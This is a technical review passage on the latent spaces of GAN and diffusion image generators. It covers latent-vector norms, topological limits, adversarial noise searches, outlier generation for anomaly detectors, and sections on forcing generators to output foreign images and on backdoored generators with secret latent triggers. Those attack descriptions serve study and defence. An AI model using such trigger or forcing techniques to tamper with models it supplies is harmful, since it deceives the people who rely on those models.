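The clearest evidence against step 2 comes from Leśniak and colleagues' experiments with DCGAN. They tried to replicate a claim they attribute to Kilcher and colleagues, that latent vectors near the origin give faulty images, and largely failed. With 100 numbers in the latent vector, images from near the origin were clearly meaningful faces, though less varied than those from ordinary draws. With 200 numbers, they were noisy but still looked like faces.

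One possible reason is that ordinary vectors surround the origin on all sides. To test this, researchers trained a generator on vectors in which a random half of the 100 coordinates was always zero. When they gave it vectors with no zeros, scaled to the usual length, the images were about as good as those from the training distribution.

In another, harsher test, the last 50 coordinates were always zero during training, so the first-layer weights attached to them received no gradient and stayed at their random starting values. At test time, the first 50 coordinates were zero and the last 50 were not, which made every test vector perpendicular to every training vector. The generator still produced sensible faces, probably because the later layers had learned to make a face from a wide range of mixtures and the random weights supplied a mixture of about the right size. When the researchers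 tripled the unfamiliar part and added it to an ordinary training vector, the larger activations could make the images unrealistic.

These results narrow step 2. For this generator, a vector's probability under the prior predicted image quality poorly. The size of the activations inside the network predicted it better, which explains why long vectors failed and short or unfamiliar ones often did not. A search that shortens its vectors may return less varied faces but few broken ones.

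The evidence comes from only one small architecture producing 64-by-64-pixel faces, and the researchers judged the images by eye. It also conflicts with White's finding that DCGAN produced weak images at the middle of straight-line paths. Leśniak and colleagues suggest that stopping training early or using a weak architecture may explain such failures. In their own runs, good images near the origin appeared only late in training.

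### Measurements on diffusion models

Short vectors degrade the output of diffusion models more. Landolsi and Kahl (2025), in *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, tested two versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of text-to-image models. They ran the model backward on photographs of one class, such as tree frogs, to obtain a noise vector for each photograph, then averaged up to 96 of these vectors. The plain average was too short and gave washed-out images with little detail. This agrees with *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (2023), which obtained better images from Stable Diffusion by keeping averages and interpolations near the typical length of a noise vector.

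Restoring the length solved the problem for small groups but not for large ones. Averages of genuine Gaussian draws, rescaled in the same way, showed no such decline, so the fault lay in the vectors recovered from photographs. Landolsi and Kahl found that these had slightly shifted averages in some channels, the layers of numbers that make up the noise. Suppose each vector is a small common offset d plus independent noise. Averaging N of them leaves the offset intact but shrinks the noise by a factor of √N. Rescaling then enlarges both, giving

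$$z' \approx \sqrt{N}\,d + e'$$

where e′ is noise of ordinary length. With 64 vectors, an offset of 0.05 becomes 0.4. Correcting the average of each channel separately greatly reduced the damage, though very large groups still gave oversaturated colours and lost detail.

A test of the noise's length can easily miss this fault. In version 1.5, the noise has 16,384 numbers at the standard image size. Adding 0.1 to each changes the length by less than one standard deviation but moves the average by about 13 standard deviations.

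Stable Diffusion's diffusion network removes noise from a compressed representation, which a VAE decoder then turns into an image. To locate the fault, Landolsi and Kahl shifted two channels in the top quarter of the noise and compared the effect with that of the same shift applied just before decoding. The late shift affected only the top quarter of the image, and its effect was hardly noticeable unless the shift was large. They concluded that the diffusion network is the sensitive part, not the decoder.

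The test generator of Maryam and colleagues repeatedly adds random changes to the starting noise. After a typical search, the noise vector was more likely than not to be longer than 99 percent of genuine draws. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) attributes the tool's poor images to a decoder working outside its reliable range, but Landolsi and Kahl's comparison suggests that the noise-predicting network is at least as likely a source.

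Optimizing the noise can also damage parts of the output that the objective does not measure. *InpaintSLat* (2026) fills in missing parts of 3D objects by adjusting the starting noise until the model reproduces the part to be kept. With more optimization steps, the noise became less Gaussian and the newly generated part grew more distorted, although the kept part remained accurate. A penalty on departures from the Gaussian mean, spread, skewness and kurtosis countered this.

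Other departures are nearly harmless. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) changed the strength of the starting noise along selected directions in a model of small face images. The directions came from the covariance of the data and were ranked by how much the data varies along them. Changes along the top 50 directions altered the content of the image, while changes along the bottom 200 had almost no visible effect. Two noise vectors that are equally improbable under the prior can therefore change the image by very different amounts.

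The decoder also has a training mismatch, because it learns from representations that the encoder makes from real images but in use receives ones that the diffusion network generates. *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (2026) gradually moved the decoder's inputs from encoded representations to generated ones and found that reconstruction quality also declined gradually. Some of that decline was unavoidable, since the inputs also corresponded less and less to the original image.

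*Sample-Aligned Decoders for Latent Generative Models* (2026) separates the two effects by holding the generated representation fixed and retraining only the decoder. Content and layout stayed the same, but the rendering changed, most of all for the kinds of representation the generator produces too often. A small classifier could tell generated representations from encoded ones with an AUC of 0.95, meaning it ranked a random pair, one of each, correctly 95 percent of the time. The generated representations came from normal sampling, so a decoder can receive inputs unlike its training data even when the starting noise is an ordinary draw from the prior.

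## Bad outputs from ordinary inputs

Some latent vectors have the typical length and look like independent noise but produce broken images. A search confined to the typical set can therefore return spurious failures. One cause is that a generator is a continuous function, so a small enough change in its input makes only a small change in the image. If real images fall into separate groups, such as sandals and handbags, the generator cannot switch abruptly from one group to the other, so some latent vectors must produce images that belong to neither.

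### Why a continuous generator must cross the gap

A set is connected, roughly, if it is all in one piece. A Gaussian prior covers the whole latent space, which is connected, and a continuous function maps connected sets to connected sets. If the real data form two separate clusters, a continuous generator that reaches both must also produce outputs in the gap between them.

Suppose every data point is either −1 or +1, equally often, and the generator turns one standard Gaussian number z into one output. Suppose also that its slope is never more than 20. Climbing from −1 to +1 then takes an interval of width at least 2/20, or 0.1. To produce the two values equally often, the best such generator centres this interval on zero:

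$$G(z) = \max(-1, \min(1, 20z))$$

The bad inputs lie between −0.05 and 0.05, where the Gaussian density is highest. The density there is about 0.399, so the interval holds about 0.1 × 0.399, or 4 percent, of all draws.

A slope of 200 would reduce the share to 0.4 percent, and reducing it to one in a million would take a slope of about 800,000. The generator could instead cross the gap near z = 2, where draws are rarer. Only 0.5 percent of outputs would then fall in the gap, but only about 2 percent would equal +1. If the generator never produced +1, it would make no bad outputs. GANs often leave out part of the data distribution in this way, a fault known as mode collapse.

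A generator with 512 latent numbers could use one of them to choose the cluster. The bad vectors would then form a thin slab in which that number lies within 0.05 of zero. The slab still holds 4 percent of draws, and its vectors have the usual length of about 22.6, because one coordinate contributes very little to the length. Tests of length, density, coordinate range or pattern would not detect them.

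### A limit on how well any generator can do

*Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth et al., 2020) proves that extra latent dimensions cannot remove the problem. The proof assumes a standard Gaussian prior and a generator whose output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. It also assumes that the real data form two equally common clusters a distance D apart, and that the generator produces both equally often.

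The proof considers the two sets of latent vectors that the generator sends to the two clusters. These sets must be at least D/L apart, so each can grow outward by D/(2L) without overlapping the other. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a standard theorem, gives the least probability that a set can gain by growing this much. If α is the precision, here the share of outputs that land in a cluster, it follows that

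$$\alpha \le 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{2L}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below x. The published theorem states a slightly looser version of this bound. For D = 2 and L = 20, the right-hand side is 0.96, so the generator in the example above is already the best possible.

More clusters make the problem worse. By the same reasoning, with the same D and L, at least 8.5 percent of outputs fall outside the data when there are ten equally common clusters, and at least 16 percent when there are a thousand. Under a further assumption about how the clusters divide the latent space, Tanielian and colleagues prove that precision falls to zero as the number of clusters grows. In their two-dimensional experiments, 25 clusters spaced 27 apart were enough to bring precision close to zero.

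Training can make a generator steeper, but the slope needed for a perfect fit grows very quickly. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, derived a lower bound for data that follow two equally common bell curves, centred at −m and m, with standard deviation 1:

$$L \ge e^{m^2/2}$$

The generator's slope must reach at least 90 for m = 3 and about 5 × 10²¹ for m = 10. When Salmona and colleagues trained models on the second case, a VAE produced many values in the gap between the two centres, while a GAN avoided the gap but lost part of the data. Some GANs, including BigGAN, limit the generator's slope to keep training stable. When Salmona and colleagues tried a limit of 1 in their own GAN, its outputs collected around one of the two centres.

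### Whether real images have such gaps

Salmona and colleagues consider it an open question whether natural images form separate clusters. They suggest that GANs do well on celebrity faces because face datasets may have no well-separated clusters. Even different classes can be connected. For example, a 9 can gradually become a 4 as its loop opens, and every shape in between still looks like a digit, although at some point people would disagree about which one. A generator that moves between classes can therefore produce valid images whose label is uncertain, as well as invalid images.

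Tanielian and colleagues tested the explanation by measuring the generator's steepness, which is how much the image changes when the latent vector is changed slightly at random. A generator that crosses gaps quickly should be steepest in the gaps, and on MNIST the steepest vectors did produce ambiguous digits, such as shapes resembling both a 0 and a 6. Discarding the steepest fifth of the images raised precision from 91.2 to 93.3 percent and lowered recall from 93.7 to 91.8 percent. These figures imply that about 17 percent of the discarded images fell outside the real data, twice the average rate, so steepness is a real but weak warning sign.

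Giving the generator a class label reduces the problem, because the generator no longer has to pass smoothly from one class to another, but gaps can remain within a class. Discarding steep vectors worked better than truncation for BigGAN's pictures of bubbles, which vary a great deal, while truncation was well suited to more uniform classes such as parachutes.

*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) identifies two ways to remove the obstacle. The designer can choose a prior made of separate pieces, or make the generator discontinuous, for example by training several generators to cover different parts of the data.

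### Predicting a bad image from its latent vector

Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues, in *Latent reweighting, an almost free improvement for GANs* (2021), trained a small network to recognize bad latent vectors before a fixed generator turns them into images. The network assigns each latent vector a weight. A discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, counting each generated image according to its weight, and the network learns to give more weight to vectors whose images the discriminator scores highly. One penalty keeps the average weight near 1, and another discourages weights above a cap m. Without the cap, the network could put nearly all the weight on a few good vectors.

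To produce an image, the method draws a vector from the prior and accepts it with probability a/m, where a is the vector's weight. On average it accepts one draw in m. An optional second stage adjusts each accepted vector to increase its weight. The table gives results for Progressive GAN on celebrity faces and StyleGAN2 on photographs of churches.

| Generator and sampling method | Precision | Recall | FID |
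|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, ordinary draws | 74.2% | 60.7% | 11.30 |
| With rejection | 80.4% | 55.7% | 10.77 |
| With rejection and adjustment | 83.3% | 52.7% | 10.75 |
| StyleGAN2, ordinary draws | 55.6% | 62.4% | 6.91 |
| With rejection | 63.3% | 57.7% | 6.31 |
| With rejection and adjustment | 72.6% | 43.2% | 6.27 |

Rejection adds little time because the generator never processes the rejected vectors. It raised the time per image from 3.6 to 4.5 milliseconds for Progressive GAN, while an earlier method that scores finished images took 49 milliseconds. The gains show that a network can learn which ordinary draws will produce bad images. They do not establish that the rejected images lay between clusters, because both datasets show a single kind of subject. Rejection also makes the images less varied, especially after the adjustment stage.

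Latent vectors that produce good and bad images can also be close together. Li, Mo and colleagues, in *Improving Generative Adversarial Networks via Adversarial Learning in Latent Space* (2022), point out that continuity keeps neighbouring images similar in their pixels but not equally realistic. For example, a cat missing an ear differs from a normal cat in only a small part of the picture. They used a version of StyleGAN2 to generate images at evenly spaced points between pairs of latent vectors. The results included a cat missing an ear, an animal with white spots on its nose, and two bodies sharing a head. StyleGAN2 rescales its latent vectors, so these defects cannot be due to vectors being too short halfway along the path.

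To repair such images, Li and colleagues move the latent vector in small steps that raise the discriminator's score:

$$z \leftarrow z - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_z \log(1 - D(G(z)))\right)$$

On STL-10, a collection of small photographs, this improved the FID of one GAN from 35.7 to 27.1. But each of the 20 steps changed every latent number by 0.05, so a vector of 100 numbers could move up to 10, the length of a typical vector. The improved score is therefore weak evidence about close neighbours. The repairs to individual StyleGAN2 images are better evidence because they moved each number by at most 0.15. In 512 dimensions, that is a distance of at most 3.4, compared with about 32 between two independent draws. However, Li and colleagues selected these examples by hand and did not measure how often such sharp changes in quality occur.

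### How far the argument applies to diffusion models

A deterministic diffusion sampler is also a continuous function of its starting noise, so it cannot produce two separate clusters without some outputs in between. But it applies its network many times, and the slopes of the steps can multiply. Fifty steps that each stretch differences by a factor of 1.5 have a combined slope of about 600 million. If the data are at −1 and +1, a sampler with that slope could produce as few as one output in 800 million in the gap between them.

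Experiments by Salmona and colleagues support this account. Their diffusion model reproduced two bell curves, centred at −10 and 10, without visibly filling the gap between them, even though its network was less steep than the GAN's generator. On images of 3s and 7s, it also kept the two digits apart but produced them in the wrong proportions.

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, found that diffusion models do sometimes generate values in the gap between modes. They trained a model on three narrow bell curves centred at 1, 2 and 3, then generated 100 million values. A small share fell between neighbouring curves, where the training data had none. Moving the third curve to 4 made values between it and its neighbour much rarer. Neighbouring curves were originally 20 standard deviations apart, as in Salmona and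 colleagues' example. The two results are compatible if such values are too rare to appear in a smaller sample.

Aithal and colleagues trace these values to the score, the direction in which the probability of the noisy data rises fastest. Late in sampling, the true score changes abruptly midway between two clusters, but the trained network learns a smoother version. When they used the true score instead of the network, no values appeared between the clusters. Training on more data made such values rarer.

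The same study found a much higher error rate on simple pictures. Each training image had one column each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon, and each shape appeared with probability one half. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5 percent of the generated ones did. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced some hands with missing or extra fingers. Aithal and colleagues regard this as the same effect, though they did not test the cause directly for hands.

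Their remedy monitors the model's prediction of the finished image during sampling. For faulty images, this prediction tends to keep changing at stages where it has normally settled. A threshold on the amount of change removed 95 percent of the faulty shape images and kept 95 percent of the good ones. For images of hands, the figures were 80 and 81 percent.

Recent theoretical papers agree that the obstacle remains, but how much it matters in practice depends on the data and on how steep the model becomes. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026), which favours a rival method, argues that deterministic diffusion and flow-matching models leave thin bridges of probability between clusters. Narrowing the bridges requires very steep changes in the direction of flow, which make sampling slow and unstable. *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees*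 (2025) derives conditions on the data that limit this steepness. *One-Shot Generative Flows* (2026) proves that no straight-line flow exists when the starting and final distributions are the same disconnected distribution. Image generators start from a connected Gaussian, so this result does not apply to them directly.

### Ordinary noise that breaks text-to-image models

Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, searched directly for noise that produces bad images. Their method, SAGE, targets the image generator itself. It starts with a random noise vector and a prompt such as "A photo of a cat", then looks for a change to the vector, of at most 1 in each coordinate, that makes the cat unrecognizable or absent.

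The search follows gradients, which tend to fade over a diffusion model's many steps. SAGE therefore adds a shortcut that carries the change to an intermediate step, and removes it before generating the final image. Several classifiers judge whether the cat is present. Classifiers also make mistakes, so Liu and colleagues added one trained only on outlines, which is less sensitive to texture and style. In a test of 40 searches, adding this classifier raised the share of failures that people confirmed from 32.5 to 77.5 percent.

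The main experiment covered 20 common kinds of object. The classifiers reported a failure in every search, and people then checked the images.

| Generator | Searches with a failure that people confirmed | Outliers among the noise vectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 80.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepFloyd | 74.6% | 14.1% |
| GLIDE | 88.9% | 8.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL | 85.0% | 7.4% |

The first three are diffusion models and the last is a GAN. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, a standard gradient search without SAGE's additions found confirmed failures only 12.5 percent of the time, and 75 percent of its vectors were outliers.

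The confirmed failures were of two main types. Some images were distorted beyond recognition and therefore invalid. Others looked natural but showed a typical background without the requested object, so they were valid but did not preserve the label.

The claim that the remaining vectors are ordinary depends heavily on the outlier test. It rejects a vector if its values fail a standard statistical test for fitting a bell curve, which also rejects 5 percent of genuine draws, or if its mean or variance is beyond a limit of 0.05 or 1.05, respectively. These limits are loose for a noise vector of 16,384 numbers, since a mean of 0.05 is more than six standard deviations from zero and a variance of 1.05 is about 4.5 standard deviations too high. The outlier test also ignores the position of each value, so it would miss any stripes that the search had introduced.

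Liu and colleagues also found connected regions around the bad vectors in which every sample gave a similar distorted image, even with different prompts. They conclude that random sampling has a meaningful chance of producing such vectors. The existence of these regions does not establish this, because even a box that includes 99 percent of the possible values of each of 16,384 coordinates would contain only about one draw in 10⁷¹. The regions also fit poorly with the topological explanation, which predicts thin boundaries where the image changes quickly, so these distortions may have another cause.

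Random draws provide firmer evidence because they need no outlier test. Liu and colleagues chose five kinds of object that SAGE had identified as fragile, including umbrellas and basketballs, and generated 25,000 images from unaltered random noise. The share of images unrelated to the prompt was 2.7 percent for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2 percent for version 1.5 and 50.5 percent for GLIDE. They also report distorted images under random sampling, but give no rate for them.

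## Exploiting the edge on purpose: forced outputs, hidden triggers and examples for detectors

A generator's distribution describes the images it usually produces, while its range contains every image it can produce from any latent vector. For a set A of images and a Gaussian prior over d numbers,

$$P_G(A) = \Pr[G(z) \in A], \qquad \operatorname{Range}(G) = \{G(z) : z \in \mathbb{R}^d\}$$

Training shapes a generator's output distribution but has much less control over its range, the set of images it can produce. An image that turns up once in 10⁴⁰ draws has no practical effect on the distribution, but it is still in the range, and an optimizer can find it directly.

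A tester who searches latent vectors and accepts every result as realistic assumes that the generator can produce only images of the right kind. Song, Shu and colleagues made this assumption as an idealization. Security researchers have tested it by trying to make generators produce something completely different. Other researchers want images just outside the normal data to train anomaly detectors.

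### Forcing a generator to reproduce a foreign image

The images that a generator can make from 100 latent numbers form a surface of at most 100 dimensions. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values, so the surface misses almost every possible image. In practice, it matters how close the surface comes to images of the wrong kind.

Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, imagined a website that runs a generator on latent vectors supplied by its users. The site checks that each vector looks like a draw from the prior, and an attacker wants it to display an offensive picture anyway. To imitate the attack, they chose a target image x, drew a random vector z and adjusted z by gradient descent to minimize

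$$d(x, G(z)) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \omega_i \left(\mu_i - m_i(z)\right)^2$$

The first term measures the difference between the target and the generated image. In the second term, μᵢ is the average i-th power of a number drawn from the prior, and mᵢ(z) is the same average over the coordinates of z. For a Gaussian prior, this term uses the first four powers, whose averages should be 0, 1, 0 and 3. Requiring the squares to average 1 keeps z close to the typical length of a vector drawn from the prior. The generator's weights stay fixed.

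The attacked models were DCGANs trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a version of MNIST with coloured backgrounds. The 128 target images were handwritten characters from many alphabets, celebrity faces, shoes, and photographs of objects outside the CIFAR-10 classes. The table converts the average errors for Gaussian priors into a typical error per pixel, as a share of the full brightness range.

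| Generator's training images | 100 latent numbers | 512 latent numbers | 512 latent numbers, no penalty on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| SVHN | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| MNIST with coloured backgrounds | 25% | 21% | 16% |

The CIFAR-10 and SVHN generators produced recognizable copies of the targets, but the digit generator failed. Pasquini and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the training images, since a generator that has learned many textures and colours can recombine them into other pictures. Using more latent dimensions also helped. A digit generator may therefore have a narrower range than a generator of photographs, but failing to copy a shoe does not mean that it produces only digits. Maryam and colleagues' digit GAN produced some images that at least one of their two assessors did not accept as valid.

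The website's check would not have stopped the attack. In 17 of the 18 combinations of dataset, prior and latent size, every forged vector passed a standard test of whether its values fit the prior, and in the other combination 99 percent passed. The forged vectors passed too often, because the test is designed to reject 5 percent of genuine draws. About 115 of 2,304 genuine vectors should fail, compared with one or two of the forged ones. A site could notice this over many requests but could not use it to reject any single vector. The test also ignores the order of the coordinates, so passing it is weaker evidence than Pasquini and colleagues' phrase "statistically indistinguishable" suggests.

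Letting the defender choose a conditional GAN's class label did not help much either. The attack still reproduced every target under every label, although the typical error for CIFAR-10 with 512 latent numbers rose from 6 to about 10 percent. The attack also made a publicly available Progressive GAN, trained on celebrity faces, produce a handwritten digit. Progressive GAN rescales its latent vectors, so an unusual vector length cannot explain this result. In one example, every image on the path between two forged vectors was also foreign, so such images need not be isolated points.

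Some GANs built from residual blocks, which each add a correction to their input, resisted the attack even when trained on CIFAR-10. Pasquini and colleagues suspect the architecture is responsible but did not establish why. Resistance to one gradient search doesn't show that these GANs can't produce the foreign images, because the search may have missed them.

### Cats and cars from a generator of faces

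In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) used a StyleGAN trained only on human faces to try to reproduce 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings. Searching the original latent space Z or the style space W did not give reasonable results. StyleGAN normally copies one style vector of 512 numbers to each of 18 layers, but they searched for a separate vector for each layer, in an extended space called W+ that has 9,216 dimensions.

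In W+, the search produced fairly good copies of all five kinds of picture. It minimized the pixel difference between the copy and the original, plus the difference between the features an image classifier extracts from each. The same search on a network with random weights gave poor results, so what StyleGAN had learned from faces evidently helped it draw cars.

When the search started from the average style vector, the final distance from that average was about 31 for faces, 71 for cats, 75 for dogs, 83 for cars and 104 for paintings. Blending two face vectors produced good intermediate faces, but blending vectors for other subjects failed, and blends between different kinds of pictures showed outlines of human faces. Abdal and colleagues conjecture that the early layers still draw a face and the later layers paint over it. They conclude that the search can copy any type of image, but that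 only the copies of faces are semantically meaningful.

The range also doesn't include every face. StyleGAN was trained on aligned photographs, and when Abdal and colleagues shifted a face 140 pixels to the right, the search could not produce a valid copy. When they erased the nose from a photograph, the generator reproduced the face without a nose. W+ can therefore represent cars and damaged faces, but some valid faces are hard to reach.

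*Improved StyleGAN Embedding* (2020) steers such a search towards regions that the generator samples often. It transforms the style vectors so that their distribution has a simple shape, then penalizes distance from the centre. The copies become less exact, but editing them gives better results. Someone restoring a particular photograph may still want the whole of W+, but a tester who needs realistic faces has good reason to give up some of it.

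### Generators with a hidden trigger

Companies often download a trained generator because training their own is expensive. *The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) studies generators that the supplier has tampered with. A backdoored generator produces normal images from randomly sampled latent vectors, but one secret vector, the trigger, makes it produce an unrelated image that the attacker chose. In one demonstration, the trigger made a StyleGAN that normally generates faces produce a stop sign.

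The trigger can be a single point, and sampling from the prior has no chance of hitting it exactly, so it doesn't have to look unusual. Rawat and colleagues tested triggers drawn at random from the prior, one at the origin, and one far out in the tail. All three kinds could work, so a check for unusual latent vectors would not reliably detect a trigger.

Because the generator is continuous, some vectors around the trigger must also give abnormal images. Rawat and colleagues prove that this makes the chance of sampling an abnormal image greater than zero, but it can still be negligible. For example, if the generator gave abnormal images whenever all of its 128 latent numbers were positive, the chance of drawing such a vector would be 2⁻¹²⁸, about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. In most of their experiments on small images, the closest of a million samples from the altered generator was no more similar to the hidden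 image than the closest from an untouched one. Standard quality scores hardly changed.

They recommend combining several defences, since none worked against every attack:

- Inspecting the network can reveal unusual connections, very large weights or units that ordinary inputs never activate. This requires access to the network itself and not just to its outputs.
- An optimizer can search for a latent vector that produces a suspected image. This recovered the hidden image from most of the small generators, but the defender has to guess roughly what to look for, and one kind of attack gave the optimizer little useful gradient to follow.
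- Further training on the generator's own normal outputs may erase the hidden behaviour, because networks tend to forget what training no longer reinforces. The defender can also train a new generator to imitate those outputs.

The experiments on foreign images complicate the second defence. If an optimizer makes a face generator draw a stop sign, someone may have tampered with the generator, or it may simply be able to produce a wide range of images. The defender therefore needs a trusted generator for comparison. In Rawat and colleagues' tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the untampered generators could not closely reproduce the hidden image, which made the tampering easier to recognize.

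Rawat and colleagues also advise protecting the random number generator, because an attacker who can predict its output might arrange for the trigger to come up. A prior made of many separate pieces is another warning sign, because the gaps between the pieces can hide the abnormal images around a trigger. But such priors are also used legitimately to help models handle data that fall into separate groups, so finding one does not prove tampering.

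### Generating near misses to train anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector, also called an out-of-distribution detector, is meant to flag inputs that belong to none of a classifier's classes. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) showed that adding a separate collection of outliers to a detector's training data improves detection, even of kinds of outlier that are not in the collection. Collecting suitable outliers takes work, because someone has to check that none belongs to the normal classes. A generator could supply them instead, and images that would spoil a search for a classifier's failures may be well suited to training a detector.

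Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021), in *Tail of Distribution GAN (TailGAN)*, trained a generator to produce images on the boundary of the normal data. They had earlier built a boundary-of-support generator from invertible networks, which allow the probability density of an image to be calculated. TailGAN brings the idea to GANs. It begins with a GAN that can estimate the density p of an image, copies its weights into a new generator T, and trains T on batches of N latent vectors to minimize

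$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,p(T(z_i)) + w_d \min_j \|T(z_i)-x_j\| + w_e\, p(T(z_i))\log p(T(z_i)) + \frac{w_s}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\|z_i-z_j\|^2}{\|T(z_i)-T(z_j)\|^2}\Big]$$

The density term pushes images away from the normal data, and the distance to the nearest training image xⱼ keeps them from going too far. The entropy term spreads the images out. The last term discourages mode collapse by growing when different latent vectors give nearly the same image. After training, T turns ordinary latent vectors into boundary images, so TailGAN exploits the edge of the data rather than the edge of the prior.

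Dionelis and colleagues report a total loss of 4.7 for MNIST digits and 14.9 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. For X-ray images of baggage, the loss is 3.2 for normal bags and 7.5 for bags with items such as knives and bottles. These figures are weak evidence that T has found the boundary. Only the distance term of the loss depends on the images being compared, so the difference shows that the generated images are closer to digits than to clothing, which would also be true of images from an ordinary digit generator.

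Low density may also be a poor guide to the boundary. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that leading generative models trained on CIFAR-10 could assign higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A generator that searches for low density under such a model would avoid house numbers, even though they are clearly outside the data.

### Outliers from diffusion models

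Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, used Stable Diffusion to make outliers for a given set of classes. Stable Diffusion represents a class name as a vector called a token embedding. They trained an image encoder to give each photograph a vector close to the embedding of its class name. Then they selected photographs whose vectors were far from their neighbours, added Gaussian noise to those vectors, and kept the noisy vectors that were farthest from the training data. They rescaled each one to the length of the original token embedding and gave it to Stable Diffusion in place of the class name, without manipulating the starting noise.

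The detector trains on 1,000 such images per class along with the real photographs. If s(x) is its estimated probability that x is normal, the training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log s(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\log(1-s(x))]\right)$$

The first part is the usual classification loss, and β sets the weight of the outlier task.

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, argue that a region of low likelihood need not be near the boundary between classes, where outliers are most informative. They start from the encoded photograph v with label y and repeatedly take a small step that increases the classifier's loss ℓ:

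$$v \leftarrow v + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_v\, \ell(f(v), y)\right)$$

The number of steps needed to change the classifier's answer gives an estimate of a photograph's distance to the boundary. The method keeps the 5 percent of photographs that need the fewest steps, pushes them two steps past the boundary and uses Stable Diffusion to turn the results into images.

The next table shows the share of real outliers that each detector accepts as normal when it accepts 95 percent of normal images. The shares are averages over several test collections, and lower is better. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 each contain 100 classes, and the ImageNet photographs are larger.

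| Outliers used in training | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (detector based on an energy score) | 80.2% | 48.7% |
| GAN images | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| Feature vectors, not turned into images | 46.7% | 44.0% |
| Du and colleagues | 40.3% | 38.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | 10.7% | 35.4% |

The large improvement on CIFAR-100 did not carry over to ImageNet-100, where the best detector without outliers already reached 41.2 percent. Even on CIFAR-100, Liao and colleagues' detector missed 40.6 percent of the outliers from a collection of scenes, but only 5.4 percent of those that were house numbers.

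Crossing a class boundary also doesn't guarantee an outlier, because the other side may be another normal class. Liao and colleagues saw images turn into other classes after more steps beyond the boundary. Du and colleagues found that images made by averaging two class embeddings often still belonged to one of the normal classes. A detector trained to treat such images as abnormal may start rejecting valid inputs.

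Other methods generate the outliers differently. *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2024) trains a diffusion model on the class labels [1, 0] and [0, 1], then gives it the unseen label [1, 1] to produce images between the two classes. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) criticizes earlier methods for locating the boundary with rough heuristics, and instead encodes the photographs with the diffusion model itself. *GOOD* (2025) describes altered embeddings as unstable and instead uses a classifier to steer sampling toward regions of low density. It notes that the pre-trained diffusion model may limit the variety of the outliers. Any such limit would also restrict the detector, which cannot learn from outliers outside the generator's range.

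### Do detectors learn anomalies or artifacts?

The training sets of Du et al. and Liao et al. use photographs as normal images and generated images as outliers. A detector could therefore separate the two by some trace of the generator, such as an unusual texture, and learn little about what makes an image abnormal. Such traces exist, since the small classifier in *Sample-Aligned Decoders* could usually tell generated representations from encoded real ones. The GAN row in the table is consistent with this problem, because training on GAN images made detection worse than using no outliers, but poor placement of the outliers could also explain that result.

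The test collections consist of real images, however, so a detector that relied only on such traces would not do well on them, and the improvements must come at least partly from something else. When Du and colleagues had Stable Diffusion draw ordinary classes that were missing from CIFAR-100, the detector missed 49.9 percent of outliers, compared with 40.3 percent with their own method. When Liao and colleagues decoded the selected photographs without pushing them across the boundary, the detector missed 99.6 percent. Images from the same diffusion model should carry similar artifacts, so the choice of what to generate clearly mattered.

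*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) compares generated and real outliers as training data for detectors. On a separate collection of real photographs, detectors trained on generated images close to the normal data did better than those trained on real CIFAR-100 photographs, which did better than those trained on real house numbers. This suggests that artifacts did not make the generated outliers useless.

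None of this rules out harm from artifacts. A more direct test would also pass normal photographs through the generator and label the results as normal, so that its traces no longer distinguished the two groups. *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion* (2024) removes one possible source of artifacts by training on the diffusion model's internal representation without decoding it into an image. The method is meant to save computation, and traces of the diffusion network itself could remain.

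Even without artifacts, generated outliers can be too easy to detect. Du and colleagues found that adding too much noise produced distant outliers that did not help the detector learn a tight boundary. *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) argues that detectors trained on earlier synthetic outliers often overlook the object itself. For example, these detectors may confuse a gazelle with a leopard because both stand in grassland.

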